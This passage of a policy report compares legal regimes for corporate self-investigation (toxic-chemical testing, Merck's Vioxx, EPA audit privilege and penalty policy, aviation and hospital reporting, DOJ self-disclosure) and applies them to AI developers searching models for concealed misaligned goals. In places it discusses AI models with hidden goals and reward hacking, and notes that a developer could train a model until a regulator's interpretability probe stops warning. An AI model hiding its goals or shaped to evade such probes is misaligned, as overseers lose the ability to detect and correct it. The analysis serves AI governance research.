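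Similarly, developers can currently answer only some questions about misalignment. Nobody can yet rule out that a model has a concealed goal, but the company in the hypothetical could have checked its suspicious signal in three weeks.

Ramakrishnan's doubts about strict liability for AI rest on the same problem. Wagner objects that Shavell's argument for strict liability assumed victims could get the evidence from someone other than the manufacturer. For most chemicals they can't, though they may be able to if the chemical causes a disease that is otherwise very rare.

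A court could instead presume that an untested chemical had caused the victim's illness unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. The manufacturer could then no longer use ignorance as a defence. But cancer has many causes, so a company might have to compensate people its product never harmed. More recently, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) has called for liability rules that require corporations to rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

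Courts are only one possible cause of the missing research. Customers cannot tell a tested chemical from an untested one and tend to assume that both are safe. If one manufacturer proves that a chemical is harmless, its competitors can sell the same chemical without paying for the study. Companies also divide product design among many departments, and each may believe that another has checked the product's safety. Wagner infers from how little manufacturers test that they choose ignorance, but expense, free-riding and confusion between departments would lead to much the same result.

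### When the law requires tests before sale

In 1984 the National Research Council, an advisory body to the American government, published estimates of how much anyone knew about the toxicity of different kinds of products. Wagner reproduces them:

| Type of substance | Enough data for at least a partial assessment of health hazards | No toxicity data |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 36% | 25% |
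| Pesticides and their inactive ingredients | 34% | 38% |
| Food additives | 19% | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 16% | 56% |
| Industrial chemicals made in large quantities | 11% | 78% |

Elsewhere in the same article, Wagner says that 92% of drugs and about 10% of unregulated chemicals had at least a partial assessment. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 10% is a share of all unregulated chemicals, while the 92% matches the estimates in the table only if it excludes every drug that lacked even minimal data.

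The corrected figures still show that companies had tested drugs and pesticides, which needed approval, much more than industrial chemicals, which did not. The approval requirement cannot be the only reason, because people swallow drugs and a maker has to study a drug's effects to know whether it works. But the council also found that industrial chemicals made in large quantities were no better tested than those made in small quantities. Without a legal duty to test, a bigger market and wider exposure had not led companies to test more.

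American drug law makes manufacturers responsible for testing their drugs. A manufacturer must get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first gives a new drug to people. It usually starts with small safety trials and ends with large ones that compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment. The manufacturer cannot sell the drug without FDA approval, and the FDA must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not provided "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe.

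The European Union applies a similar principle to industrial chemicals. Under its REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company must register a substance and supply data on it before making or importing a tonne or more a year. The regulation's term for this is "no data, no market". The required tests increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Companies that register the same substance must share the results of animal tests and divide the cost, so they gain much less by waiting for a competitor to pay.

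REACH also requires companies to update a registration when they have, or could reasonably be expected to have, new knowledge of a substance's risks. Because REACH combines this constructive-knowledge standard with required tests, companies can't easily plead ignorance at registration or afterward.

Companies can still submit weak data. REACH lets them replace some tests with results from a similar substance if they can justify the comparison, and the European Chemicals Agency has often rejected their justifications. In 2020, after checks found many incomplete registrations, the EU raised the share of registrations the agency must examine from 5% to 20%. Until then, a company could register a substance with poor data and be fairly confident that nobody would examine it closely.

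### The Vioxx trial that Merck did not run

Even when drugs must pass strict tests before sale, companies still have choices about what to study afterwards. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999, after Merck had run the required trials. In 2000 another Merck trial compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with arthritis. The patients taking Vioxx had four to five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen.

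The result could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation, but a trial designed to measure heart risk could have tested both. According to internal documents that The New York Times described in November 2004, Merck's research and marketing executives discussed such a trial in May 2000 and decided against it. The scientists doubted that it was feasible because it might have required 50,000 patients. The slides for the meeting also listed commercial objections, including that Merck had no pressing marketing need for the trial and that running it would send an unfavourable message.

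Merck relied instead on trials it was conducting for other purposes. One of these tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. By September 2004, 46 of the 1,287 patients taking Vioxx in that trial had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 of the 1,299 taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that month, more than four years after the meeting.

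In 2000 the executives, much like the manager in the hypothetical, had a worrying signal with an innocent explanation and respectable reasons not to pay for the study that would have settled the matter. Their commercial objections suggest that fear of the answer played some part, but a 50,000-patient trial would have been a huge undertaking for any company. Merck also kept collecting heart data in its other trials, which a company set on staying ignorant would have avoided. The case does show that a company that had met all its testing duties could leave the most important remaining question open for years.

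Waiting was not obviously bad for business either. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx, which was less than two years' sales of the drug at the 2003 rate of about $2.5 billion a year.

### Watching a drug after approval

Drug makers must also monitor a drug after it goes on the market. They must review reports of harm from any source and tell the FDA within 15 days about any harm that is both serious and unexpected. Under FDA rules, sending such a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm. Doctors and patients can also report to the FDA directly, so the company does not control all the evidence.

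This system works best for unusual injuries. A doctor is likely to suspect a new drug if a healthy young patient's liver fails. But many older people have heart attacks without taking the painkiller Vioxx, so a doctor whose patient had a heart attack had little reason to blame the drug. Only a comparison of large groups could reveal the extra cases. Concealed misalignment could be equally hard to recognise from individual complaints if the resulting failures looked like ordinary software errors.

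When the executives met in 2000, the FDA had little power to make a company study a drug it had already approved. Companies often promised further studies as part of an approval. In September 2005 the FDA counted 1,231 outstanding studies for drugs, and companies had not begun 65% of them. In 2007 Congress gave the agency the power to order a study or trial of a serious risk and to fine companies that did not comply.

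For a drug already on sale, the FDA can use this power only if it learns of new safety information. This resembles the circle in the old TSCA but does much less harm, because trials before approval and reports from doctors give the agency evidence to act on. The arthritis trial of Vioxx would probably have been enough for the FDA to use the power. An AI regulator with the same power would need a comparable supply of early evidence, and the laws in California and New York do not provide one. Like section 8(e), they require developers to report certain incidents but not to run any particular search for misalignment.

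### Why the drug model does not yet fit interpretability

Lawmakers could copy the drug model by forbidding the release of a powerful AI model until its developer had searched it for misalignment. The earlier example shows how a developer might respond. A search with a 60% chance of finding misalignment cost the developer $75 million on average, including $30 million for the search itself. Suppose the law also accepted a shallow search that cost $1 million to run and had a 5% chance of finding misalignment. That search would cost the developer less than $5 million on average. If the release were worth several billion dollars, the developer would run a search to get permission, but it would choose the shallow one.

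Toxicologists can largely prevent firms from relying on weak tests because they have agreed on what an adequate test is. For example, international guidelines for a cancer study in rats call for at least 50 animals of each sex at each dose, an untreated comparison group and about two years of observation. A regulator can therefore reject a study that used ten rats for a month. The National Academies report that the National Research Council compared existing studies of industrial chemicals with reference protocols and judged 57 of 170 inadequate. Nobody could grade interpretability studies this way today, because the field has no standard procedure.

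Toxicologists can also check their tests against known dangers. By 1991, virtually all the specific chemicals known to cause cancer in people had also caused it in rodents. AI researchers have no comparable collection of models whose hidden goals arose naturally. They can train misalignment into test models, but they don't know how closely it resembles the kind they fear.

A law can still require an imperfect method. Regulators have relied on tests in rats for decades, even though rats are an uncertain guide to people. The National Research Council recommended a battery of 33 tests for chemicals, but thought that 11 could be enough where people had few ways of being exposed. Interpretability researchers could similarly agree on a modest set of checks long before they could prove a model safe.

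However, a fixed set of checks would create another problem. A developer that knew which probe a regulator would use could train its model until the probe no longer gave a warning, something a chemical company cannot do to make a molecule pass a test on rats. The developer might even do this unintentionally, by keeping the versions of the model that passed.

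## Did protection for environmental self-audits make firms look harder?

A government can make the results of self-audits less dangerous to firms instead of ordering the audits. American governments have tried this in environmental law since the 1990s. A company that checks whether its factories break pollution rules produces a written list of violations, compiled by people who know the site. Prosecutors can demand the list, neighbours can ask for it in a lawsuit, and an employee can mail it anonymously to EPA.

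*Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (Stafford, 2005) reports that when EPA published guidance on self-audits in 1985, some companies feared the agency would use audit reports for "witch hunts". In 1986 EPA adopted a policy of not requesting the reports routinely, but it could still seek them when it had other evidence of a violation. In a 1990 case against the Dexter Corporation, a federal court in Connecticut refused to recognise a privilege for environmental audits because it would impede EPA's enforcement of the Clean Water Act.

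### Privilege and immunity

State legislatures responded with two kinds of protection. Audit privilege keeps a firm's own compliance audit out of evidence, even if the firm tells no one what it found. Audit immunity removes or reduces the penalties for violations, but only if the firm finds, reports and corrects them itself.

Oregon passed the first of these laws in 1993. Oregon, Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana and Mississippi granted only a privilege, Rhode Island granted only immunity, and a number of other states granted both. By Stafford's count, half the states had some kind of audit or self-disclosure policy by 2001.

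### How the Texas law works

Texas protects audits that began on or after May 23, 1995. The current version of its law is the Texas Legislature's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Audit Privilege Act* (2017). To get immunity under it, a company that runs a paint factory, for example, would take these steps:

1. Before the audit, it tells the regulator which part of the factory it will examine, when it will start and what the audit will cover.
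2. It finishes within six months, unless the regulator allows more time.
3. If it finds a violation, it promptly reports it by certified mail, before the regulator has detected the violation or begun investigating it.
4. It corrects the violation within a reasonable time and cooperates with any investigation.

Under the Texas law, the company then owes no civil or administrative penalty. But the law doesn't count technical and remedial measures as penalties, so the regulator can still order the company to install a filter or clean up a spill. The equivalent for AI developers would be removing the sanction but keeping the safety response.

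The company gets no immunity if it broke the law knowingly, if the violation injured someone or created an imminent and substantial risk of serious harm, or if it gained a clear advantage over its competitors by saving money. It can also lose its immunity if it repeatedly commits significant violations without trying to correct them.

The privilege applies whether or not the company reports anything. It covers the audit report and the interviews, photographs, laboratory results and drafts behind it. Nobody can use these in a civil lawsuit or an administrative hearing, and state inspectors may not ask for them during a visit. The privilege doesn't apply in criminal proceedings. A court can't make an employee testify about the audit, though she can still testify about a spill she saw.

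The privilege does not cover data that the law already requires the company to collect, the regulator's own samples, or information from independent sources. A judge can read the report in private and release part of it if the company claimed the privilege for a fraudulent purpose or if the report shows a violation that the company did not promptly try to correct. A company that knowingly claims the privilege for material it does not cover can be fined up to $10,000.

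In 2013, Texas extended these protections to companies that audit a site before buying it, according to the *Guide to the Audit Privilege Act* from TCEQ, the state's environmental regulator. A prospective buyer has an unusually good reason to look, since it did not cause the violations and can still decide not to buy. The privilege remains in force, and its main section, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Scope of Privilege* (2026), has the same wording as in the 2017 law.

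### EPA's alternative

EPA chose to reduce penalties without keeping anything secret. It issued an interim policy in April 1995 and a final one that December, which it revised in 2000. This Audit Policy divides a civil penalty into two parts. One recovers what the firm gained by breaking the law, such as the interest it earned by postponing an expensive repair. The other, which EPA calls the gravity-based penalty, is the punishment.

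Under EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a firm escapes the whole punitive part if it meets nine conditions:

1. It found the violation through an audit or a systematic compliance programme.
2. It found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that a law, permit or settlement required.
3. It told EPA in writing within 21 days.
4. It came forward before an official investigation, a complaint by outsiders or a whistleblower's report.
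5. It corrected the violation within 60 days, or told EPA in writing that it needed longer, and repaired any harm.
6. It agreed in writing to prevent the violation from happening again.
7. It had not committed the same or a closely related violation at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious harm, could not have created an imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an existing order or settlement.
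9. It cooperated with EPA and supplied the information the agency needed.

If a firm found the violation by chance but meets the other eight conditions, EPA cuts the punitive part of the penalty by 75%. In either case, EPA will generally not recommend that prosecutors charge the firm, although it may recommend charges against individual employees.

The 21 days begin when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation "has, or may have, occurred." A firm therefore can't postpone the deadline by declining to confirm a suspicion. EPA advises firms in doubt to disclose and let the authorities decide.

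Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by putting off a new filter, and EPA would normally add a punitive penalty of $500,000. If inspectors discovered the violation, the owner would pay $700,000. If the owner found it in an audit and met all nine conditions, it would pay $200,000, and if it found the violation by chance and reported it, $325,000. EPA can still collect the $200,000 so that companies that bought their filters on time aren't at a disadvantage to one that waited. It may waive this part if the gain is insignificant.

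The policy is only guidance. Companies cannot enforce it in court, EPA may depart from it in a particular case, and the Justice Department can prosecute regardless of what EPA recommends. A summary by EPA (2021) lists the same nine conditions and full waiver more than twenty years after the agency revised the policy.

### Why EPA opposed privilege

EPA has firmly opposed state privilege and immunity laws since the 1990s. It objected that a privilege can stop a state from investigating even the most serious violations. A privilege also keeps audit reports from the authorities and the people harmed, even though a report may explain what caused a violation, how much harm it did and how to prevent another. EPA objected that immunity prevents regulators from imposing a penalty that fits the violation. It also thought both kinds of law were unnecessary because its own policy already rewarded firms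 for disclosing violations.

The last point is hard to accept as it stands, because EPA's policy doesn't protect companies from private lawsuits. A company that worries more about being sued by its neighbours than about its regulator gains little from a lower government penalty. But EPA was right that a privilege disadvantages the neighbours, who had no say in it.

EPA also reserved the right to sue over violations of federal law that a state had forgiven, and federal courts had unanimously refused to recognise an audit privilege in government investigations. The state laws therefore protected companies less than their wording suggests. If these laws had little effect on how hard firms looked for violations, that may be partly because firms did not trust the protection.

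### Who came forward, and with what

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the Audit Policy to disclose actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. The total reached nearly 28,000 facilities by 2020, according to EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication. EPA considered the policy a success, and 88% of the users who answered its survey said they would use it again.

The violations that firms disclosed were mostly small. Pfaff and Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), compared the cases in EPA's public file on the policy from 1994 to 1999 with violations in general. Firms typically disclosed something like a failure to send EPA a required report. Judged by the fine before any reduction, the disclosed violations were less serious than those EPA discovered itself. A missing report can matter a great deal if it concerns a large store of toxic chemicals,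 but most cases were not of that kind. The file is incomplete, however. Stafford found that it included only 7 of the 31 disclosure cases listed on one EPA regional office's website.

Perhaps audits mainly turn up paperwork problems because those are the most common. Firms may also repair serious violations quietly and report the minor ones. EPA's penalty formula would encourage this. If inspectors had a 20% chance of discovering the missing filter, the owner's expected penalty for staying silent would be $140,000, less than the $200,000 it would pay after disclosing. Disclosure would save the owner money only if the chance of discovery were above about 29%. For an unfiled report that saved the company $1,000 and carried a $20,000 punitive penalty, silence would cost $4,200 on average and disclosure at most $1,000. The policy therefore encourages disclosure most when the firm gained little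 money from the violation.

The chance of discovery also seems to affect who comes forward. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, studied what led facilities to use the Audit Policy. The working-paper version, *Turning Themselves In*, reports that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action, or if EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny. It also reports some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged disclosure, but none that privilege laws did. That makes sense, because a firm doesn't need to disclose anything to benefit from a privilege.

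Not every study found that inspections had an effect. Stretesky's *Corporate self-policing and the environment* used a case-control design, comparing companies that used the policy with companies that did not, and found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made companies more likely to use it. The evidence that official pressure leads firms to disclose violations is therefore mixed, though it is better than the evidence that privilege does.

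Disclosures also don't show how hard a firm looked. A company might report more because it audits more, or because reporting what it already knew has become cheaper, as it did for the chemical companies that sent EPA information from their files in the 1990s. The nearest thing to direct evidence on auditing is a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, which EPA cited in support of its policy. More than half the companies said they would audit more in exchange for lower penalties on violations they found and corrected, but they were only stating an intention, and they had an interest in lower penalties. In the same survey, over 90% of the companies that already audited said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did, so the prospect of inspection was motivating audits before EPA offered any reduction in penalties.

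### Did firms comply better?

If protection led firms to find and correct more faults, inspectors should later have found fewer. Stafford tested this with records from 1992 to 2001 on about 9,500 facilities that produced or managed large quantities of hazardous waste. She counted a facility as violating the rules in a given year if inspectors found any violation, leaving out violations that firms disclosed themselves.

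Inspectors don't choose sites at random, and nobody records violations at a site they don't visit. Stafford therefore used a pair of equations, one for the chance that a facility had an inspection and one for the chance that it broke the rules, and estimated them together. She allowed for the amount of waste, past inspections and violations, and differences between states. These are her estimates for a typical facility in New York under different combinations of policies:

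| Policies in force | Chance of an inspection in a year | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 21% |
| Federal Audit Policy | 31% | 18% |
| Federal policy and state privilege | 28% | 15% |
| Federal policy, state privilege and state immunity | 32% | 16% |
| All of these and a state self-disclosure policy | 22% | 12% |

State self-disclosure policies, which resemble EPA's but generally don't require an audit, had the largest estimated effect. They reduced the chance of a violation by an estimated four percentage points, even though inspections became much rarer.

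The estimates for the federal policy and for immunity are weak. The federal policy had a statistically significant overall effect on violations in only two of EPA's ten regions, raising them in one and lowering them in the other. Stafford marks the small increase associated with immunity as significant, but the estimate is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it may well be due to chance.

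The result for privilege is firmer, and Stafford suggests that privilege may have encouraged firms to set up audit programmes that reduced violations. However, she had no data on which firms audited, because they did not have to tell EPA. She could also count only the violations that inspectors found, and privilege makes violations harder to find. If inspectors are not allowed to ask for an audit report, as in Texas, they may miss faults that the report would have revealed, so recorded violations could fall without any improvement at the factories.

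Data on pollution would have less of this problem. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, followed facilities after they had reported their own violations and found that their compliance and environmental performance improved. A 2008 version of the research reported fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but Toffel and Short found strong evidence of this only among facilities that already had clean records. A company that was becoming more careful anyway might both report a violation and have fewer accidents, so the improvement does not show that the policy caused either change.

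Regulators responded by inspecting the self-reporters less. This looks justified for the facilities with clean records, but it could backfire if firms could reduce inspections by reporting something as minor as a late form. *Virtue or Else*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, summarises other work by Short and Toffel, which found that firms kept their promises to police themselves more because regulators were watching than because regulators threatened them.

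Two studies of auditing itself reached conflicting results. In *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, Khanna and Widyawati studied factories owned by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Factories whose parent company had an audit programme complied better with the Clean Air Act in the same period. Because firms choose whether to audit, Khanna and Widyawati estimated that choice together with compliance, to avoid attributing to audits what careful firms would have done anyway.

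Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011), in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance*, made a similar correction using data on manufacturing facilities in Michigan. They found that auditing had no significant long-run effect on compliance with hazardous-waste rules or on the chance of an inspection. Larger facilities and those under stricter rules were more likely to audit, while facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to.

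Both results could be right, because an audit might help for a year and then lose its effect, or work better for air pollution than for waste. Treating a parent company's programme as if all its factories followed it may also be a problem. In *Standardization and the Impacts of Voluntary Program Participation* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2015), the estimated effect of auditing depended on whether the analysis accounted for a firm's incentives to run its facilities uniformly. The Michigan study measured audits where they happened, which makes its null result somewhat more persuasive, but it covers only one state.

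Together, the studies provide evidence that lower penalties lead firms to report minor violations, at least where inspectors might find them anyway. They provide much weaker evidence that an audit privilege makes reluctant firms search harder.

### A privilege for misalignment investigations

If a state gave AI developers a privilege for investigations of misalignment, it would ease only their fear of lawsuits. A developer whose commitment required the $2 billion safety response in the earlier example would still lose a net $1.5 billion if it found evidence of misalignment, because the privilege would not reduce the cost of postponing a launch or retraining a model.

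The case without a commitment is more favourable. With the earlier figures, an accident costs the developer $5 billion, or $15 billion if a written record shows that it knew of the misalignment, and a $200 million restriction on who may use the model cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 2%. A developer that never looked would expect to lose $500 million. After a finding, its expected costs would be:

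| What the developer does | No privilege | Privilege in every case | Privilege only if it responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model unchanged | $1.5 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| Restricts who may use it | $500 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Makes the full response | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |

There is a real argument for a privilege. Without one, the developer's best choice after a finding costs $500 million, so it gains nothing by looking. With either kind, the finding is worth $200 million to the developer, and the public is safer because the developer restricts the model.

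A privilege fails if no cheap restriction would work. A developer with an unconditional privilege could then release a model it knew to be misaligned and be no worse off than if it had never looked. Texas avoids this by withdrawing the privilege from firms that do not promptly try to correct what they found. But under that condition, a finding would leave the developer $1 billion worse off, so it would again prefer not to look. A privilege can therefore encourage searches for faults that are cheap to deal with, and the environmental policies seem to have had most of their effect on faults of that kind. A concealed goal that nobody knows how to remove would not be cheap to deal with.

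Victims would lose more from a privilege for AI developers' investigations than they do from the one for environmental audits. A family that suspects a factory of poisoning its well can have the water tested, and the Texas privilege doesn't cover the result. The victims of a misaligned model can't examine its activations unless the developer lets them. In the earlier example of $1 billion in harm, an investigation raised the victims' chance of proving the cause from 10% to 50%. If a privilege covered the investigation, their chance would stay near 10%, and under strict liability they would lose $400 million in expected compensation.

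They would lose this evidence only where the developer would have investigated anyway. If the privilege prompted the search, the evidence would not otherwise exist. A privilege would therefore do the most harm at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which already investigate some kinds of misalignment, and the most good at a company like Cedar, which has no interpretability team. The Michigan results suggest that companies like Cedar would be slow to use it.

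An audit privilege could also harm other developers. If one company discovered that a common training method produced concealed goals, its competitors would need to know the cause and the remedy. EPA did not want firms to hide those parts of an audit report. Under the Texas law, a firm can show its report to employees, contractors, lenders, insurers, possible buyers and officials without giving up the privilege, though some of these disclosures require a confidentiality agreement. The list does not include competitors, so a developer under a similar law might hesitate to warn them. Lawmakers could add competitors to the list and exclude test methods and known failures from the privilege.

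Developers could also easily claim a privilege too broadly. The Texas law covers memoranda and drafts as well as finished reports, and a developer could describe much of its ordinary safety research as an audit. A $10,000 fine would not discourage a company with billions of dollars at stake. In the Meta case, the judge could override the claim of privilege only by applying the crime-fraud exception.

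Copying EPA's approach would leave the evidence available to victims but create other problems. The 21 days for disclosure would give the team in the hypothetical just enough time for its three-week check. Sixty days might be far too short to correct a concealed goal, though EPA lets firms ask for longer. EPA also excludes violations that may have created an imminent and substantial danger, which could rule out the findings that matter most. The agency refused relief on grounds of harm or danger fewer than a dozen times between 1995 and 2020, so either it applied the exclusion leniently or firms with dangerous violations rarely came forward. Findings from legally required searches would not count as voluntary, so the policy could reward only what a developer did beyond the legal minimum.

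The biggest difference is the chance of discovery. A factory owner who keeps quiet about a leaking tank knows that inspectors might find it, while an AI developer that keeps quiet about a suspicious probe reading knows that almost nobody else could. Without outside inspection, a policy like EPA's would probably lead developers to report mainly visible faults, such as reward hacking that customers would have noticed anyway.

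Texas's requirement that firms announce an audit beforehand would be worth copying regardless of what protection came with it. If developers had to tell a regulator when they began an investigation, which model it covered and how far it would go, the regulator could see whether investigations became more frequent or more thorough after the law changed. Stafford could not make this comparison for hazardous waste because EPA had no such record.

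## Can penalties be softened without softening the safety response?

EPA's Audit Policy cancels much of the punishment for a violation but still requires the firm to correct it. An AI law could similarly waive the punishment for misalignment but still require the safety response.

Suppose the $2 billion that a finding costs the developer in the earlier example consists of a $0.8 billion sanction and $1.2 billion for the safety response. The developer expects to lose $0.5 billion if the misalignment stays hidden. The table shows what happens if the government waives the sanction for developers that find and report misalignment themselves.

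| | Sanction applies | Sanction waived |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the obligation | $2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Developer's net loss from a finding | $1.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Developer's expected loss from running the $30 million search | $75 million | $51 million |

The waiver removes more than half the net loss, but the developer still prefers not to look. Even if the search itself were free, the developer would lose $21 million on average by looking. Leniency alone would remove the incentive to avoid a finding only if the safety response cost less than $0.5 billion.

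Waiving the fine costs society nothing directly, because a fine only moves money from the developer to the government. A finding is worth $8.8 billion to society whether or not the developer pays.

### How large should the discount be?

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how to reward people for reporting their own offences without encouraging more offences. Suppose 300 of 1,000 factories spill chemicals, inspectors visit a tenth of all factories, and the fine is $1 million. A factory that spills then expects to pay $100,000 on average. If the government lets factories report their own spills and pay a fixed fine of $100,000 instead, the expected cost of a spill stays the same, so the offer doesn't encourage spills. If all 300 report, inspectors need to visit only a tenth of the other 700, which saves 30 visits. Owners who dislike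 risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a $1 million fine.

A complete waiver would be too generous in this example, because a factory could spill and report for free. The right discount depends on the chance of discovery. If outsiders had a 10% chance of discovering a concealed goal, a developer facing an $800 million sanction should pay at most $80 million for reporting it. The chance is probably lower for a goal that only interpretability could reveal, so a nearly complete waiver seems reasonable.

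But Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders already know what they did, so their analysis fits Ash, the hypothetical developer that has traced its model's deception to a mechanism and must decide whether to report it. Cedar has nothing to report, however large the discount for reporting, because it never funded interpretability research.

### When an audit creates the evidence

In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) studied firms that must investigate before they can discover or repair a fault. Their opening case is the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado, where an expensive internal review found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, though it would never have known of the violations without the company's review.

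In their numerical example, regulators have a 30% chance of detecting a harm if the firm has investigated and a 15% chance if it hasn't. Suppose the harm is $3 million and the fine is $10 million. A firm that has investigated expects to pay $3 million in fines if it doesn't repair the fault, so it will make the repair whenever that costs less than the harm. A firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $1.5 million. If the repair costs $2 million, society would gain $1 million from it, but the firm is better off not investigating, even if investigating is free.

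An audit can also reveal faults that aren't worth repairing. If the repair would cost $4 million, investigating doubles the firm's expected fine. Under a negligence rule, the firm would owe nothing for leaving such a fault alone, but it would still have too little reason to look for faults worth repairing.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose fining a firm $10 million if it investigated and $20 million if it did not. The expected fine is then $3 million either way, so investigating no longer increases it. Unlike EPA, the two would give the lower fine even to firms that neither repaired nor reported what they found.

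Regulators usually can't tell whether a firm investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three substitutes:

| What determines the fine | Fines for the $3 million harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How regulators caught the firm | $4 million if they found a revealing internal document, $24 million if they did not | A firm could write documents without investigating seriously |
| Whether the firm reported the harm | $3 million if it did, $20 million if regulators discovered the harm themselves | A firm could report small harms and hide large ones |
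| Whether the firm would have repaired the fault if it had known | $10 million, plus at least another $10 million if it would have | Regulators must know what the repair would have cost |

The fines in the first row assume that when regulators catch a firm, they find revealing documents 70% of the time if it investigated and 20% of the time if it didn't. Pfaff and Sanchirico give the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the expected fines match only if it is four-thirds of the harm.

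The first substitute would nearly reverse current practice, since documents showing that a company knew of a danger usually increase the damages. After a disaster, few legislators would defend a rule that reduced damages for a developer because its files contained a warning. The third substitute, which Pfaff and Sanchirico call "inverse negligence", is easier to defend. It resembles Ramakrishnan's suggestion of extra damages for developers that fail to investigate, but it would apply only to faults that were worth repairing.

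In the AI example, the government could waive the sanction for developers that find misalignment and impose a larger one if outsiders find it first. With a 10% chance of outside discovery, the larger sanction would have to reach $7 billion before a finding stopped costing the developer money, and $17 billion before the $30 million search became worthwhile. Pfaff and Sanchirico assume that fines can be as high as necessary, but fines this large might bankrupt some developers. Firms in their model also choose only whether to investigate, not how thoroughly, so a shallow interpretability search could earn the same discount as a deep one.

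### Pilots and airlines

Several existing schemes waive punishment but keep the duty to make things safe. One of the oldest is in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that people in aviation were not sharing safety information, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*. The FAA thought people would report more if the reports didn't go to the regulator, so NASA has collected them since 1976.

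Suppose a pilot descends below her assigned altitude by mistake. She sends NASA a report, and NASA returns a time-stamped strip with her name on it as proof of filing. NASA removes everything in the report that could identify her and promptly passes urgent safety information to the FAA. The FAA can't use her report against her, but it can still act on other evidence, such as radar data.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that she broke the rules, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if:

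- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unqualified;
- the FAA had not found her in violation in the previous five years;
- she reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

By the late 2010s, NASA was receiving about 100,000 reports a year under the scheme, and AOPA, a pilots' association, says pilots often file to get the waiver. But pilots mostly report mistakes they have already noticed, so the number of reports doesn't show that the waiver makes anyone look harder for faults.

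A similar scheme could protect an interpretability researcher who reports a suspicious signal, but anonymity would be much harder to maintain. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, while only a few companies build the most powerful models, so a description of the model might be enough to identify the developer.

The FAA has also offered companies a waiver. Under its *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009), an airline that discovered an inadvertent violation could receive a letter of correction instead of a fine. To qualify, the airline had to tell the FAA immediately, ordinarily within 24 hours, and before the agency learned of the violation some other way. It also had to stop the violation at once and agree with an inspector on a "comprehensive fix", with dates for each step and a later self-audit to check that it had worked.

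An earlier case shows why the requirement to stop immediately matters. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required crack inspections on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure even though the airline kept flying the planes for several more days. The supervisor had softened the safety response along with the penalty. The FAA later proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. Under the 2009 rules, a senior manager had to confirm in writing that the company had acted immediately to end the violation.

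### Hospitals

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects American hospitals that send analyses of medical errors to approved patient safety organisations, which compare errors from many hospitals and advise on how to prevent them. With limited exceptions, patients can't use these analyses in lawsuits, but they can still sue and use their medical records as evidence. Hospitals must still meet any other duties to report errors.

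A government inspection report in 2019 found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, worked with such an organisation. This level of participation doesn't show that the scheme made patients safer. A patient also has a medical record separate from the hospital's analysis. Someone harmed by a model's concealed goal would often have no comparable record unless the law required developers to keep the model and its activity logs.

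### Corporate crimes

In March 2026 the US Justice Department adopted its first department-wide policy on companies that report their own crimes. It covers everything except certain antitrust cases. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), prosecutors will not charge a company that voluntarily reports misconduct, fully cooperates and promptly fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A company that reports in good faith but misses one of the requirements for voluntary disclosure can still get an agreement not to prosecute and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the usual range.

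The company must give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims even if it escapes prosecution, as McCarter & English's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains. It must also analyse the cause and discipline the employees responsible, whom the Department of Justice still intends to pursue.

The department announced its first decision not to prosecute under the policy a week after adopting it. According to the National Law Review's *Firms May Avoid DOJ Prosecution With Voluntary Self-Reporting* (2026), the medical device maker Balt had reported bribing a doctor at a French hospital. Balt could hardly have investigated, reported and corrected the bribery in one week, so the policy probably did not prompt Balt's investigation. Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy* describes a later decision involving an eye-care company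 in New Jersey. Neither case shows how many companies now investigate themselves more thoroughly.

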